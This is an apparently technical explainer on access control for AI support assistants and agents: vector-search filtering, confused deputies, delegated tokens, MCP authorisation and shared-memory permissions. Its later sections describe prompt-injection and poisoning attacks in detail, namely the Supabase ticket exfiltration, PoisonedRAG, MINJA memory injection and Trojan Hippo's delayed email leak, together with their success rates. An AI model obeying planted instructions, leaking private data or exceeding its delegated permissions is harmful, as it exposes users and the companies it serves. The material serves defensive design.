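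Tonglet recommends moving the check ahead of the model loading and removing the risky settings from clients' requests. A company needs both changes, because moving the check alone would still let a user with permission to create a collection take control of the server. HiddenLayer advised companies to use the Rust server or let only trusted machines connect until a fix was available. More generally, before the authorisation check a server should do only what it needs to identify the caller and the object. It should not save or download anything, or run code that the caller has chosen.

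### Filtering before or after a search

Fetching note 71 requires checking access to one entry, but a search may involve thousands. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists three common places to enforce access rules: a filter on labels attached to each chunk, a separate index for each group, and a gateway in front of the database. Some newer designs alter the embeddings so that searches under one policy do not match documents under another. According to the paper, this isolation does not guarantee confidentiality.

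A system that filters by label can do so before or after it looks for the closest embeddings. Suppose it retrieves the $k$ closest chunks and then removes those the user may not read. If she may read a share $p$ of the store, and permission is independent of relevance, the expected number left is $kp$. With the top ten results and access to 5% of documents, that is

$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

The chance that nothing remains is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. To keep ten results on average, the system would have to retrieve 200.

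Permission and relevance are rarely independent. A customer who asks about her own router will tend to match notes on her own case, so more results will pass the filter. If she asks about something covered mostly in other people's notes, nearly all the closest matches will be notes she isn't allowed to read. The filter may then leave her with no results, even though the store holds slightly weaker matches she could read.

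The same shortage can occur with row-level security in PostgreSQL when a query uses pgvector, the extension that adds vector search. Alibaba Cloud's documentation gives an example in which the index supplies 40 candidates by default and 10% of rows pass the filter, leaving four on average. Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can continue scanning until it has enough results or reaches a set limit, according to pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans*. If a user has access to very few rows, the scan may still reach the limit before it finds enough results.

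Filtering after the search keeps forbidden text private as long as the filter runs before anything goes to the model. But it lets people with write access to one part of the store interfere with everyone else's results. If someone fills her own section of a shared index with entries that closely match a common question, those entries may fill the whole list of candidates. The filter then removes them for users who cannot read that section, leaving those users with no results. If the system filters before searching, entries that a user cannot read never take up places in the list.

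The simplest way to filter before searching is to compare the question with every permitted embedding. This exact search is slow for large collections, so most vector databases use an approximate index such as HNSW, a graph that links similar embeddings and lets a search move from neighbour to neighbour. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, finds the documents that pass the filter and then chooses between the two methods, generally using exact search when few documents remain.

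The router company's store is small enough for exact search. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, used exact search for groups below roughly 2,600 to 3,000 embeddings because it was faster than HNSW at small sizes. A user with access to 5% of the company's 40,000 chunks can read 2,000, which is below that range.

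### The cost of separate indexes

Larger organisations can build a separate index for each role, so that a search covers only documents the role may read, but a document open to ten roles then takes up space in ten indexes. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that balances search time against memory use. It starts with one index for everything and repeatedly moves roles into new ones, choosing the moves that save the most search time for the memory they use. It stops when it reaches a memory limit.

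The test used a million passages from Wikipedia, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. The baseline was PostgreSQL with one shared index and row-level security filtering the results. The table compares top-ten searches that found 95% of the true closest matches. It gives memory as a multiple of what the shared index needs.

| Simulated organisation | Average share a user may read | Memory for an index per role | Memory for an index per combination of roles | HoneyBee against the shared index |
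|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times as fast with 1.4× memory |
| Random permissions | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9× memory |
| Layered roles, up to three per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | Over twice as fast with about 3× memory |
| Layered roles, up to nine per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain |

HoneyBee works best when each user can read only a small part of the store and roles follow a clear structure. With random permissions, few roles share enough documents to be worth grouping. When users hold many roles, they can read so much of the store that filtering wastes little effort. The benefit also grows with the number of results retrieved. When retrieving the top 100 results in the hierarchical organisation, HoneyBee was 13.5 times as fast as the shared index and used 1.24 times the memory.

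Han and colleagues divide documents more finely, by the exact set of roles allowed to read them, and then merge or copy these groups within a storage limit. On three datasets, their main method answered searches 8.7 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee on average. They ran the comparison themselves, and both studies used simulated permissions, so a real company could see quite different gains. For users allowed to read more than 80% of the documents, Han and colleagues use one shared index with a filter instead.

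These are measurements of speed, and a partition is not necessarily a security boundary. HoneyBee's partitions can contain documents that some of their users aren't authorised to read, so it still filters the results. A company that dropped the filter because it had partitioned the data would expose those documents.

Copies also make the store harder to update. If three partitions contain the returns article, the ingestion service has to replace the article's chunks in all three. If it misses one, employees in some roles will still see the old 30-day return window while their colleagues see the new 14-day one.

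The firm that sells the assistant to 40 companies has an easier choice if those companies share no documents, because it can give each one a separate index without storing anything twice. It can then filter within each index.

### Trying every role on every route

The permission matrix tells testers what each principal should be able to do. They still have to try it on each route, because MemClaw handled the same entry differently in a search and in a direct fetch. For the support assistant, the forbidden requests might include these:

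| Route | Forbidden request | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A customer searches for the exact wording of a stranger's note | Neither the results nor the assistant's answer contains the note's marker |
| Fetch by identifier | A customer requests a stranger's note by its number | The response is the same as for a number that doesn't exist |
| Add | A customer submits a comment with a stranger's case number | The stranger's case has no new note |
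| Update | A support worker moves a note from her case to a colleague's | The note is still on her case |
| Delete | An editor deletes a published article without approval | The article and its chunks are still there |
| Bulk import | A support worker uploads a file of articles | The index is unchanged |
| Index administration | The ingestion service switches the assistant to last month's index | The assistant still uses the current index |
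| Older versions of the interface | Each caller repeats the requests above | The outcomes are the same |

The matrix has seven principals, and a caller who hasn't signed in makes eight. If testers try each caller on each of the eight routes, using an entry the caller owns, one that belongs to someone else in the same company, and one that belongs to another tenant, there are $8 \times 8 \times 3 = 192$ combinations, which happens to match the number of MemClaw probes. A program can run them all, and testers can remove by hand any that make no sense, such as an entry owned by someone who hasn't signed in.

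Each principal has to be tested with its own credential, because a tenant-wide key or the table owner's account bypasses the rules being tested. The tests also need requests that should succeed, because a service that refuses every request would pass all the tests of forbidden ones. In one of these, an editor should change 30 days to 14, and the test should check that the change reaches the index, in case a duplicate filter rejects it.

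Testers should compare the store before and after every refused request, and watch for files the server saves or connections it opens, because an "access denied" message would not have revealed the ChromaDB flaw. They should also repeat some requests with an expired session, with an entry that has no scope label, and with the decision service switched off. In all three cases, the system should refuse the request and change nothing.

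One attempt per combination is usually enough for fetches and writes, because the same code makes the same comparison every time. Searches need many differently worded attempts. If $n$ independent searches produce no leaks, the true leak rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so showing that it is under 1% takes around 300 searches without a leak.

The company should run all the authorisation tests before each release. The test program can take its list of routes from the server's code and block the release if any route has no tests. A developer who adds an import function then has to decide who may use it before it can be released.

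## Whose permissions an agent uses when it acts for someone

When a support worker corrects a note herself, the system checks whether she has permission to change it. If she asks an agent to correct it, there are two principals, the worker and the agent, and their permissions may differ. The company has to decide whose permissions count. If the system checks only the agent's, the agent can become a confused deputy, using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

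### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, kept statistics on how people used it. To let the compiler save these statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in its own folder, which also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

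Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to save statistics with its own authority and debugging output with the user's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the folder exposed. Blocking the whole folder would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

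Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of two authorities to use. But some programs needed more than two, and Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and entitles its holder to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability for her output file. She would have no capability for the billing file, so she couldn't direct the compiler to it.

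In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition of when a program is free of confused deputy attacks.

### A customer's message changes an article

Suppose the router company adds a form for reporting mistakes in articles. An agent reads the reports and fixes typos and broken links. The company gives the agent an editor's credential and, for these small corrections, waives the rule that a second editor must approve.

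A customer then reports that the returns article should allow 60 days instead of 14. The agent treats this as an ordinary correction and changes the number. Because the agent uses an editor's valid credential, the article system saves the change and logs it under the editor's name. After the next ingestion run, the assistant tells every customer that they have 60 days.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions, and this case meets all of them. The user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. Intent isn't one of the conditions, and a customer who misremembered the policy would cause the same damage as a fraudster.

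The problem is harder to control with agents than it was with the compiler. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on wording, its authority comes from a chain of people and services, and the hostile request may be hidden in a document or email. Tymshare could reproduce the compiler's fault because the compiler wrote wherever the user told it to, but the router company's agent might reject one report about the return window and accept another that makes the same claim in different words.

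### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated the problem using a support database hosted on Supabase, a PostgreSQL hosting service, and the coding assistant Cursor. A developer asked Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contained instructions that an outsider had written for the agent. The agent followed them, reading private data from elsewhere in the database and writing it into a text field that the outsider could see.

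The database had row-level security, but the agent connected with a privileged role that bypasses all such policies, as Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objects that its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The two descriptions are compatible because PostgreSQL enforced the policies for ordinary users and exempted the agent's role, as designed.

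This was a researchers' demonstration, and Supabase said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a real leak of customer data through MCP. But the setup was plausible, because many people who build software with AI work directly on their live databases, as Supabase acknowledged.

A read-only connection would have stopped the agent from writing the data into the ticket. The agent could still have read the data and sent it out through another tool, such as email. Supabase also recommends that a person approve each tool call, but warns that people tire of checking and start approving everything.

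In the case of the router company's false report, the customer who reported the mistake was the agent's user, in the sense that the agent was acting on her request. In the Supabase demonstration, the user was a developer, who was probably entitled to read the whole database, and the hostile request came from a third party. A system that checked only the developer's permissions would have allowed that request.

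### Three designs

An agent can act with its own service account, with its user's full permissions, or with only those permissions that both of them have. The last option is the intersection of two sets. If $P(u)$ contains the user's permissions and $P(a)$ the agent's, the agent may do only what is in

$$E(u, a) = P(u) \cap P(a)$$

For the agent that handles mistake reports, the sets might be

$$P(\text{agent}) = \{\text{read articles},\ \text{read reports},\ \text{update articles}\}$$

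$$P(\text{customer}) = \{\text{read articles},\ \text{read her own case notes}\}$$

$$P(\text{editor}) = \{\text{read articles},\ \text{read reports},\ \text{update articles},\ \text{approve drafts}\}$$

When the agent works for a customer, the intersection is $\{\text{read articles}\}$, so the agent cannot change the return window for her. When it works for an editor, the intersection contains all three of the agent's permissions but not the editor's right to approve drafts.

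| Situation | Agent's own account | User's full permissions | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks the agent to change the return window | Agent changes it | Refused | Refused |
| An editor asks for a summary of reports, and one report tells the agent to approve a draft | Refused | Agent approves it | Refused |
| An editor asks for a summary of reports, and one report tells the agent to change the return window | Agent changes it | Agent changes it | Agent changes it |
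| The agent runs overnight with no user | Works | Needs a stored user credential | Nothing to intersect with |

A service account is the simplest design and the only one that works naturally when nobody is using the agent. But it effectively gives every user the agent's permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who cannot open the personnel database but asks an agent with access to it for everyone's salary.

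Giving the agent the user's full permissions prevents this, because the agent can do nothing for her that she couldn't do herself. The drawback, as when the review agent borrows an editor's role, is that hostile text can get the agent to use any of her rights. If an administrator asks such an agent to summarise a web page, instructions in the page could get it to change the company's access rules.

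The intersection avoids both problems but still fails in the third row, because the editor and the agent may both update articles. Only the task rules the change out, since a summary requires no writing. If $T$ is the set of operations that the task needs, the limit becomes

$$E(u, a, T) = P(u) \cap P(a) \cap T$$

For the summary, $T = \{\text{read articles},\ \text{read reports}\}$, so the agent cannot update anything. The system has to fix $T$ before the agent reads any reports, because text in a report could otherwise lead the agent to request more permissions. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a design in which the agent writes its whole plan before it reads outside data. Hostile text can then corrupt the data that passes between steps but cannot add a new action.

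### When the intersection is too small

Sometimes an agent legitimately needs a permission that its user lacks. The answering service saves a note when a case closes, but customers have no permission to add notes, so a strict intersection of their permissions would prevent the service from saving any. The review agent needs notes on closed cases, but editors may not read case notes, so under the same rule the agent could not do its job if an editor started it.

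Saving a note resembles writing the compiler's statistics. The service does it for the company's purposes, so it can use its own authority. The full rule for agent $a$ is then

$$\text{allow}(op, ob) \iff (op, ob) \in P(u) \cap P(a) \cap T \ \ \vee\ \ (op, ob) \in O(a)$$

where $O(a)$ is a short list of operations that the agent performs on its own account. The company has to write this list carefully, because every entry is a potential confused deputy. An operation is safer if the system chooses its object. The note service adds to whichever case is open, and the customer cannot name another one, as Tymshare's user named the billing file.

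The agent that handles mistake reports could have just one such operation, proposing a draft. A customer's report could then lead to a draft, and an editor would decide whether to publish it. The review agent could likewise run as a scheduled job under its own account, although its drafts might reveal details from case notes to editors who aren't allowed to read those notes.

### Agents that call other agents

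A delegation chain often has more than two links. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks one agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox requests a payment. The first agent forwards this request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can identify the calling agent, but it can't determine that the request came from an email.

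To prevent this, the system has to intersect the permissions along the whole chain. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) expresses the rule as

$$D \subseteq \bigcap_{j=1}^{k} C_j$$

where $C_j$ is the set of operations that link $j$ allows and $D$ is what the last agent may do. The user allowed only reading, so the intersection contains no payments, whatever the finance agent may do in other tasks. No agent in the chain can add a permission that an earlier link withheld. *Agent-ZTA* treats this as an established rule and adds that the limit may shrink further over time. If the company discovers that an agent has been reading hostile text, for example, it can withdraw some of the agent's rights before its credential expires.

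*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes other ways a person can restrict delegation. They can make it expire, limit how many times agents may pass it on, or require several people to authorise it. For example, an editor could let an agent correct one article for ten minutes and forbid it from involving any other agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires each agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a human's grant. This helps investigators after a bad write, but the grant can still be too broad.

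### Short-lived tokens

To enforce these limits, the agent needs a credential that covers one task. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, provides access tokens, which an authorisation server issues and programs attach to their requests. If an editor asks an agent to correct the returns article, the exchange could work as follows:

1. The agent sends the authorisation server proof that the editor has signed in, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for permission to update the article.
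2. The server confirms that both of them have that permission and issues a signed token. The token names the editor, the agent, the article, the permitted operation, and the article system as its *audience*, the only service that should accept it. It expires in five minutes.
3. The agent sends the token with its change.
4. The article system verifies the token, checks its own current rules, saves the change, and logs both the editor and the agent.

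*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardised a protocol for exchanging one token for another. It supports impersonation, where the new token identifies only the user, and delegation, where the token also identifies the program acting for the user. The router company needs delegation because, with impersonation, the article system could not distinguish the editor's drafts from her agent's.

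Support for this is still uneven. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing standards have a field for the acting program but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token.

A short token lifetime mainly protects against theft, because someone who finds the token in a log an hour later cannot use it. But if a hostile report reaches the agent while the token is valid, five minutes is long enough to change an article. *Proof-of-Continuity* also points out that whoever holds a token can use it, whether or not the action follows from the original request. An agent that holds tokens for two customers could use the wrong one, so code outside the model should choose the token for each call and never show it to the model.

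### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP is one of the main ways to connect agents to a store, so its rules affect many of these systems. Its authorisation specification of July 2026 makes authorisation optional. A server that supports authorisation and communicates over HTTP should follow the specification. A program that runs on the user's machine and communicates directly with the client should take its credentials from its environment instead.

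For servers that implement it, the specification has several strict requirements:

- The client sends a token with every HTTP request and never puts it in the web address.
- The client names the server it wants to use when it requests the token.
- The server checks that the authorisation server issued the token for it, and rejects all others.
- The server never forwards the client's token. To call another service, it obtains a separate token for that service.

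Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends but does not require short token lifetimes. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the ban on forwarding tokens. A service that receives a forwarded token may wrongly treat it as already checked, and its log may show the wrong source for the request. Under the same guide, a server must not accept an identifier for saved work, such as a shopping cart, as proof of identity, and should tie each identifier to the user it verified.

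The guide uses "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy does, to mean an attack in which a malicious program exploits a user's earlier consent to obtain access in that user's name. Following that part of the guide does not prevent a customer's message from leading an agent to edit an article.

Under the specification, clients should request only the permissions they need. When a client lacks one, the server can identify it in its reply, and the client can request a new token that combines it with the permissions it requested before. Combining them spares users repeated interruptions, but an agent that starts with read access and later needs to write once may keep write access for the rest of the session. The company can avoid this by using a separate token for the write and discarding it afterwards.

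These rules do not compute the intersection of the user's, agent's and task's permissions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorisation server establishes who is calling and what they have been granted, while the MCP server decides whether the token is valid there and whether its own policy allows the call. The company has to write that policy. The specification's example permission, `files:write`, covers a whole class of objects, so the article system must check which article the agent is trying to change.

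### Permissions for shared memories

An agent's memory may combine information from several sources, each with its own access rules. In *Collaborative Memory*, Rezazadeh and colleagues at Accenture handle this with two graphs that can change over time, one recording which users may use which agents and the other recording which agents may open which resources, such as a database. Each memory permanently records when it was created, which user and agents contributed, and which resources they used.

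Let $A_u$ be the agents that user $u$ may currently use, and $R_a$ the resources that agent $a$ may currently open. For a memory $m$, $A_m$ and $R_m$ are the agents and resources behind it. While serving user $u$, agent $a$ can draw on the memory only if

$$A_m \subseteq A_u \quad \text{and} \quad R_m \subseteq R_a$$

An agent can retrieve a memory for a user only if the user has access to every agent that contributed to it and the retrieving agent has access to every resource used to create it. Suppose a billing agent uses payment records to save a memory about a refund. A support worker who isn't allowed to use the billing agent can't get that memory through any agent. Someone who is allowed to use the billing agent still can't get it through an agent that lacks access to payment records.

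The system applies the rule at each request, so if an administrator removes a permission, the system also hides older memories that depend on it. This works only if the record of sources is complete. If an agent uses the refund memory to answer a question and saves the answer, the new memory must also list the payment records as a source, even though nobody opened them this time.

Memories are either shared or private to the user who contributed them. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so private memories need a further condition that $u$ is the contributor. Separate write policies control what goes into each tier, and can remove names or block some content. A read policy can then limit or filter what the agent receives.

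Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three simulations:

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Five users with full access to six specialist agents | Accuracy averaged above 90%. Shared memory cut resource use by up to 61% when half the questions overlapped, and 59% when three-quarters did |
| Four business roles with unequal access, 200 invented questions | Fewer resource calls than with separate memories. No correct answers to measure accuracy against |
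| Five users whose permissions the researchers gradually granted and then revoked | Accuracy rose and fell with access. Users reached only permitted agents and resources |

These results show that sharing can save work without giving everyone the same access. The simulations didn't test how well the design resists attack, because nobody in them tried to get around it. Rezazadeh and colleagues also warn that their system's language models may occasionally breach a policy. The graphs are ordinary data that code can check exactly, so the risk is mainly in policies that rely on a model to redact or classify text.

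The access formula controls only who can receive a memory. A user who gets an agent to save something false in the shared tier can therefore mislead everyone with the same access. Deciding whether to trust that entry requires a separate step, called endorsement.

### Whether instructions can replace enforcement

Telling the model which actions are allowed would be much simpler. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this approach on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, using a catalogue of 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and analytics. Each agent had permission to use tools from one area, and each of 200 adversarial tasks encouraged it to use a tool from another.

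There were 50 tasks of each of four types. Some requested the forbidden action outright, and some only implied it. Others claimed a senior position to override the rules, or began with a harmless request and followed it with a forbidden one. Depending on the task, the model saw between 71 and 182 tools. Uppala ran every task under three conditions and measured how often the model chose a forbidden tool:

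| Model | No guidance | Explicit list of permitted tools | Proxy hides forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

For the first column, nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden, and they often chose the one that best suited the request. Those rates are therefore not evidence of disobedience, although the paper's abstract describes them as occurring despite explicit instructions. The second column tests whether the models follow instructions. A written list helped Llama and Haiku a great deal and Qwen only a little, but every model still broke the rule.

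Claims of seniority were especially effective against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the list. Even Llama's 4% is too high for a permission check. If ten customers a day tried this on the router company's assistant, about 146 attempts a year would succeed at that rate. A determined attacker could also keep rewording a request until it worked.

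The rates may not carry over to other systems. All three models are small, and newer ones may follow a list more closely. The main test also forced the model to choose a tool every time, even when refusing would have been better. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the written list, Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's 11.5% in the main test therefore probably overstates how often it would break the rule in ordinary use.

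The zeros in the last column follow from the design. A proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, sends the model only the tools that its role permits. If the model names a hidden tool anyway, a second check blocks the call. The proxy's median processing time was 1.5 milliseconds. In Uppala's test of 140 legitimate requests, the proxy blocked no permitted calls, but hiding tools changed the models' success rates. Llama's rose from 77.9% with the written list to 82.1% with tools hidden, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%.

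This guarantee covers only the choice of tool. An agent that is allowed to use "update article" can still enter the wrong return window. The proxy also checks the agent's role, not the user's, so it would not have stopped the mistake-report agent from acting on the customer's message. Uppala lists further gaps, including stolen signing keys, hostile text in the tools' descriptions, and requests that pass to another agent with broader permissions.

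Supabase similarly found that warning a model not to follow commands inside query results reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its product wrapped the results in these warnings, and the company tested them on weaker models that were easier to fool.

### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Uppala's results are evidence against leaving access decisions to the model that does the work. A separate model might do better. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dedicated reasoning engine that takes into account the user's role, relationship with the agent and apparent purpose, as well as the setting and the relevant laws and norms.

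They argue that a choice between "allow" and "deny" is too crude for agents. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst ask for a summary of the same financial report. The manager gets specific figures and client information. The analyst gets a general overview without the sensitive figures or client names, whereas an ordinary rule might give the analyst everything or nothing.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) relies more on explicit rules. Its software intercepts each tool call and sends the details to a central server, which can allow the call, deny it or refer it to a person. A rule can depend on the agent's identity, the tool and its inputs, the destination, or what the agent did earlier in the session. For example, the router company could write a rule that blocks all article changes once an agent has read a customer's message. Developers can add the software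 to an existing agent with only about ten lines of code.

Supporters of fixed rules can reply to Li and colleagues that an attacker writes much of the evidence the engine would evaluate, and can describe a harmless purpose or a formal business setting as easily as an honest user can. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which adaptive attacks got past defences that relied on improving the model.

Li and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They keep the engine separate from the main model, which is vulnerable to prompt injection, and want to combine a neural part that interprets context with a symbolic part that applies formal rules. The symbolic part would make decisions predictable and open to inspection. But the guarantee comes from the rules, and a correct rule still gives the wrong answer if the neural part misreads the situation. Li and colleagues also suggest building the controls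 into the agent to reduce delays, which would weaken the separation they consider essential.

Fixed rules only cover cases that somebody anticipated. A rule can stop an agent from changing articles after reading a report, but it cannot distinguish a genuine correction from a false one. Perhaps for this reason, *AgentGuard* also offers checks by a language model and by people. Neither paper measures how many attacks its design would stop or how many legitimate requests it would refuse. *AgentGuard* also depends on software on the agent's side to report who is calling and to carry out the server's decision. An attacker who took over that software could bypass *AgentGuard*, so the article system would still need its own check.

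The argument for nuance is stronger for reading than for writing. An agent can give an analyst part of a report, but it can't usefully make part of a change to a return window. The nearest equivalent is to save the edit as a draft for an editor to approve, which a fixed rule can do.

The company can use both if the model may only remove permissions. Let $J$ be the set of operations that the reasoning model considers appropriate. The limit on what the agent does for a user then becomes

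$$E = P(u) \cap P(a) \cap T \cap J$$

An attacker who completely fools the reasoning model can make $J$ as large as she likes, but the other three sets still apply. A customer who convinces the model that she runs the company still can't edit the returns article. The model can also refuse an editor's legitimate correction, so editors need a way to make changes without going through the agent.

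## How ordinary queries and outside documents change the store

A customer with no right to edit the returns article may still change the answers other customers get about returns. She can post a claim on a public page that the ingestion service copies, or include it in a question that the answering service saves. Either way, a program with permission to write to the store adds the claim for her.

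Roles cannot prevent this because the access rule $\text{allow}(s, op, ob)$ depends only on the session, the operation and the object, not on the new text or its source. If the ingestion service may add chunks to the index, the rule allows it to add both a page of the official manual and a stranger's forum post.

### Two writes that pass every check

Suppose the router company opens a public forum and adds its threads to the index, because customers there solve problems that the articles don't cover.

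1. A forum member posts that the company takes routers back for 60 days. Any member may post, so the forum accepts it.
2. That night the ingestion service fetches the new threads and cuts them into chunks.
3. It adds the chunks to the index. PostgreSQL finds that the ingestion account has the `INSERT` privilege and accepts them.
4. The log names the ingestion service as the writer.
5. Another customer asks about returns. The search finds the forum chunk as well as the official one, and the model has to choose between 60 days and 14.

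Every check gave the right result. Intersecting the ingestion service's permissions with a user's would not have helped, because the service runs overnight with no user.

The other route starts with a question. So far the answering service has saved each note to the customer's own case. Suppose the company also wants the assistant to reuse solutions that worked, so it sets up a nightly job that copies the notes, with names removed, into a shared collection of solved cases.

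1. A customer asks whether she can return a router after 50 days. She adds that someone in a shop told her the limit is now 60.
2. The assistant accepts this and answers yes.
3. The answering service asks the note service to save the exchange. The case is open, so the note service adds the note.
4. The nightly job, which has permission to write to the shared collection, copies the note there.
5. The assistant retrieves it when other customers ask about late returns.

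This customer may have been lying, or the shop may have misinformed her. The store ends up the same.

Signing entries does not stop an attacker from using outside documents to get false entries into the store. *MemLineage* describes an attacker who plants only the parts of a false entry in these documents and waits for the agent to combine them in a summary. The agent then signs the summary with a genuine signature, which proves who wrote the entry but doesn't show which sources it came from.

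### Sources that anyone can write to

Ask Astro, a support chatbot audited by Trail of Bits, was an early example of the forum route because it gave community posts the same weight as official manuals. The auditors found that giving more weight to posts under a vendor employee's name would not have solved the problem, because bugs in the ingestion code let attackers forge both threads and the names in them. The developers have since fixed those bugs.

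The firm argues that no algorithm can reliably tell whether a post is misleading, so any RAG system that includes community content will index some bad posts. It recommends that companies have their own staff review the store regularly rather than rely on forum moderators, whose goals may differ from theirs. The audit describes attacks that the code allowed but does not report that anyone carried one out.

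In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how little text an attacker has to plant. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes passages that rank high enough for the search to retrieve them and lead the model to the false answer. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not read the store, query the model or try out the search system. With five planted passages per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the false answer to 97% of the chosen questions in one dataset.

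Those tests used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 and assumed that the attacker could get the passages into the store. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or working from inside the company. An outsider can't add passages in these ways if the company indexes only articles its editors have approved.

According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack also works only when the search retrieves more planted passages than correct ones. This protects facts that many documents repeat, but it does less for the router company, whose return window appears in a single article. Because chunks overlap, the index may hold the correct return window twice, so three high-ranking forum chunks could outnumber the correct ones.

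### Questions that write

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack, MINJA, that requires no documents. It works on agents that save past exchanges in a memory shared by all users and retrieve similar ones as examples. The attacker asks ordinary-looking questions that include a false claim, for instance that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent works the claim into its reasoning and saves the exchange. When someone else later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the saved examples, copies their reasoning and looks up the wrong patient.

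Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In most tests they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions left a false record in memory. The agents followed the planted reasoning on an average of 76.8% of later questions about the target, with rates ranging from 57.0% on one medical database to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

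The shopping agent saved an exchange only if the user's feedback indicated that it had carried out the request correctly. This offered no protection, because the attacker was the user giving the feedback. A GPT-4o filter that screened questions using instructions written for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 attack questions on one medical database, but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. With more general instructions, the filter caught 53 of the 135 shopping-agent attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on the same medical database.

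Dong and colleagues doubt that permission controls would stop MINJA, because the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else. They also argue that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking the victim's account. But that attack is much harder because the attacker first has to defeat the login system, whereas any user of a shared memory can mislead any other.

MINJA can also succeed far less often when the store already holds correct entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical attack with an empty memory and then with six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from about 53% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference.

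This retest covered one pair of patients and used far fewer attack questions than the original. Dong and colleagues' own results varied between systems. When they raised the number of ordinary questions in memory from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the other, and it barely changed for the shopping agent. They suggest that questions in the first database look so alike that correct records crowd out the false ones. A store full of good entries therefore protects common topics best. Newly launched assistants and questions that customers rarely ask get little of this protection.

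### Content that waits

Planted content can also sit unused for months. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested an email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker sends the user one email containing an instruction, which the assistant saves to its memory when she asks it to read her inbox. Nothing visible happens until she mentions her finances, health, taxes, identity documents or a legal matter in a later session. The assistant then emails her message to the attacker, who never had access to the memory.

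The table shows how often this worked after 100 unrelated sessions. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker received all the personal details in the user's message.

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails written for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of facts the assistant chose to save | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts that a second model extracts from each conversation | 80% | 85% | 0% |
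| A searchable archive of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| The most recent history, kept in the context | 100% | 60% | 35% |

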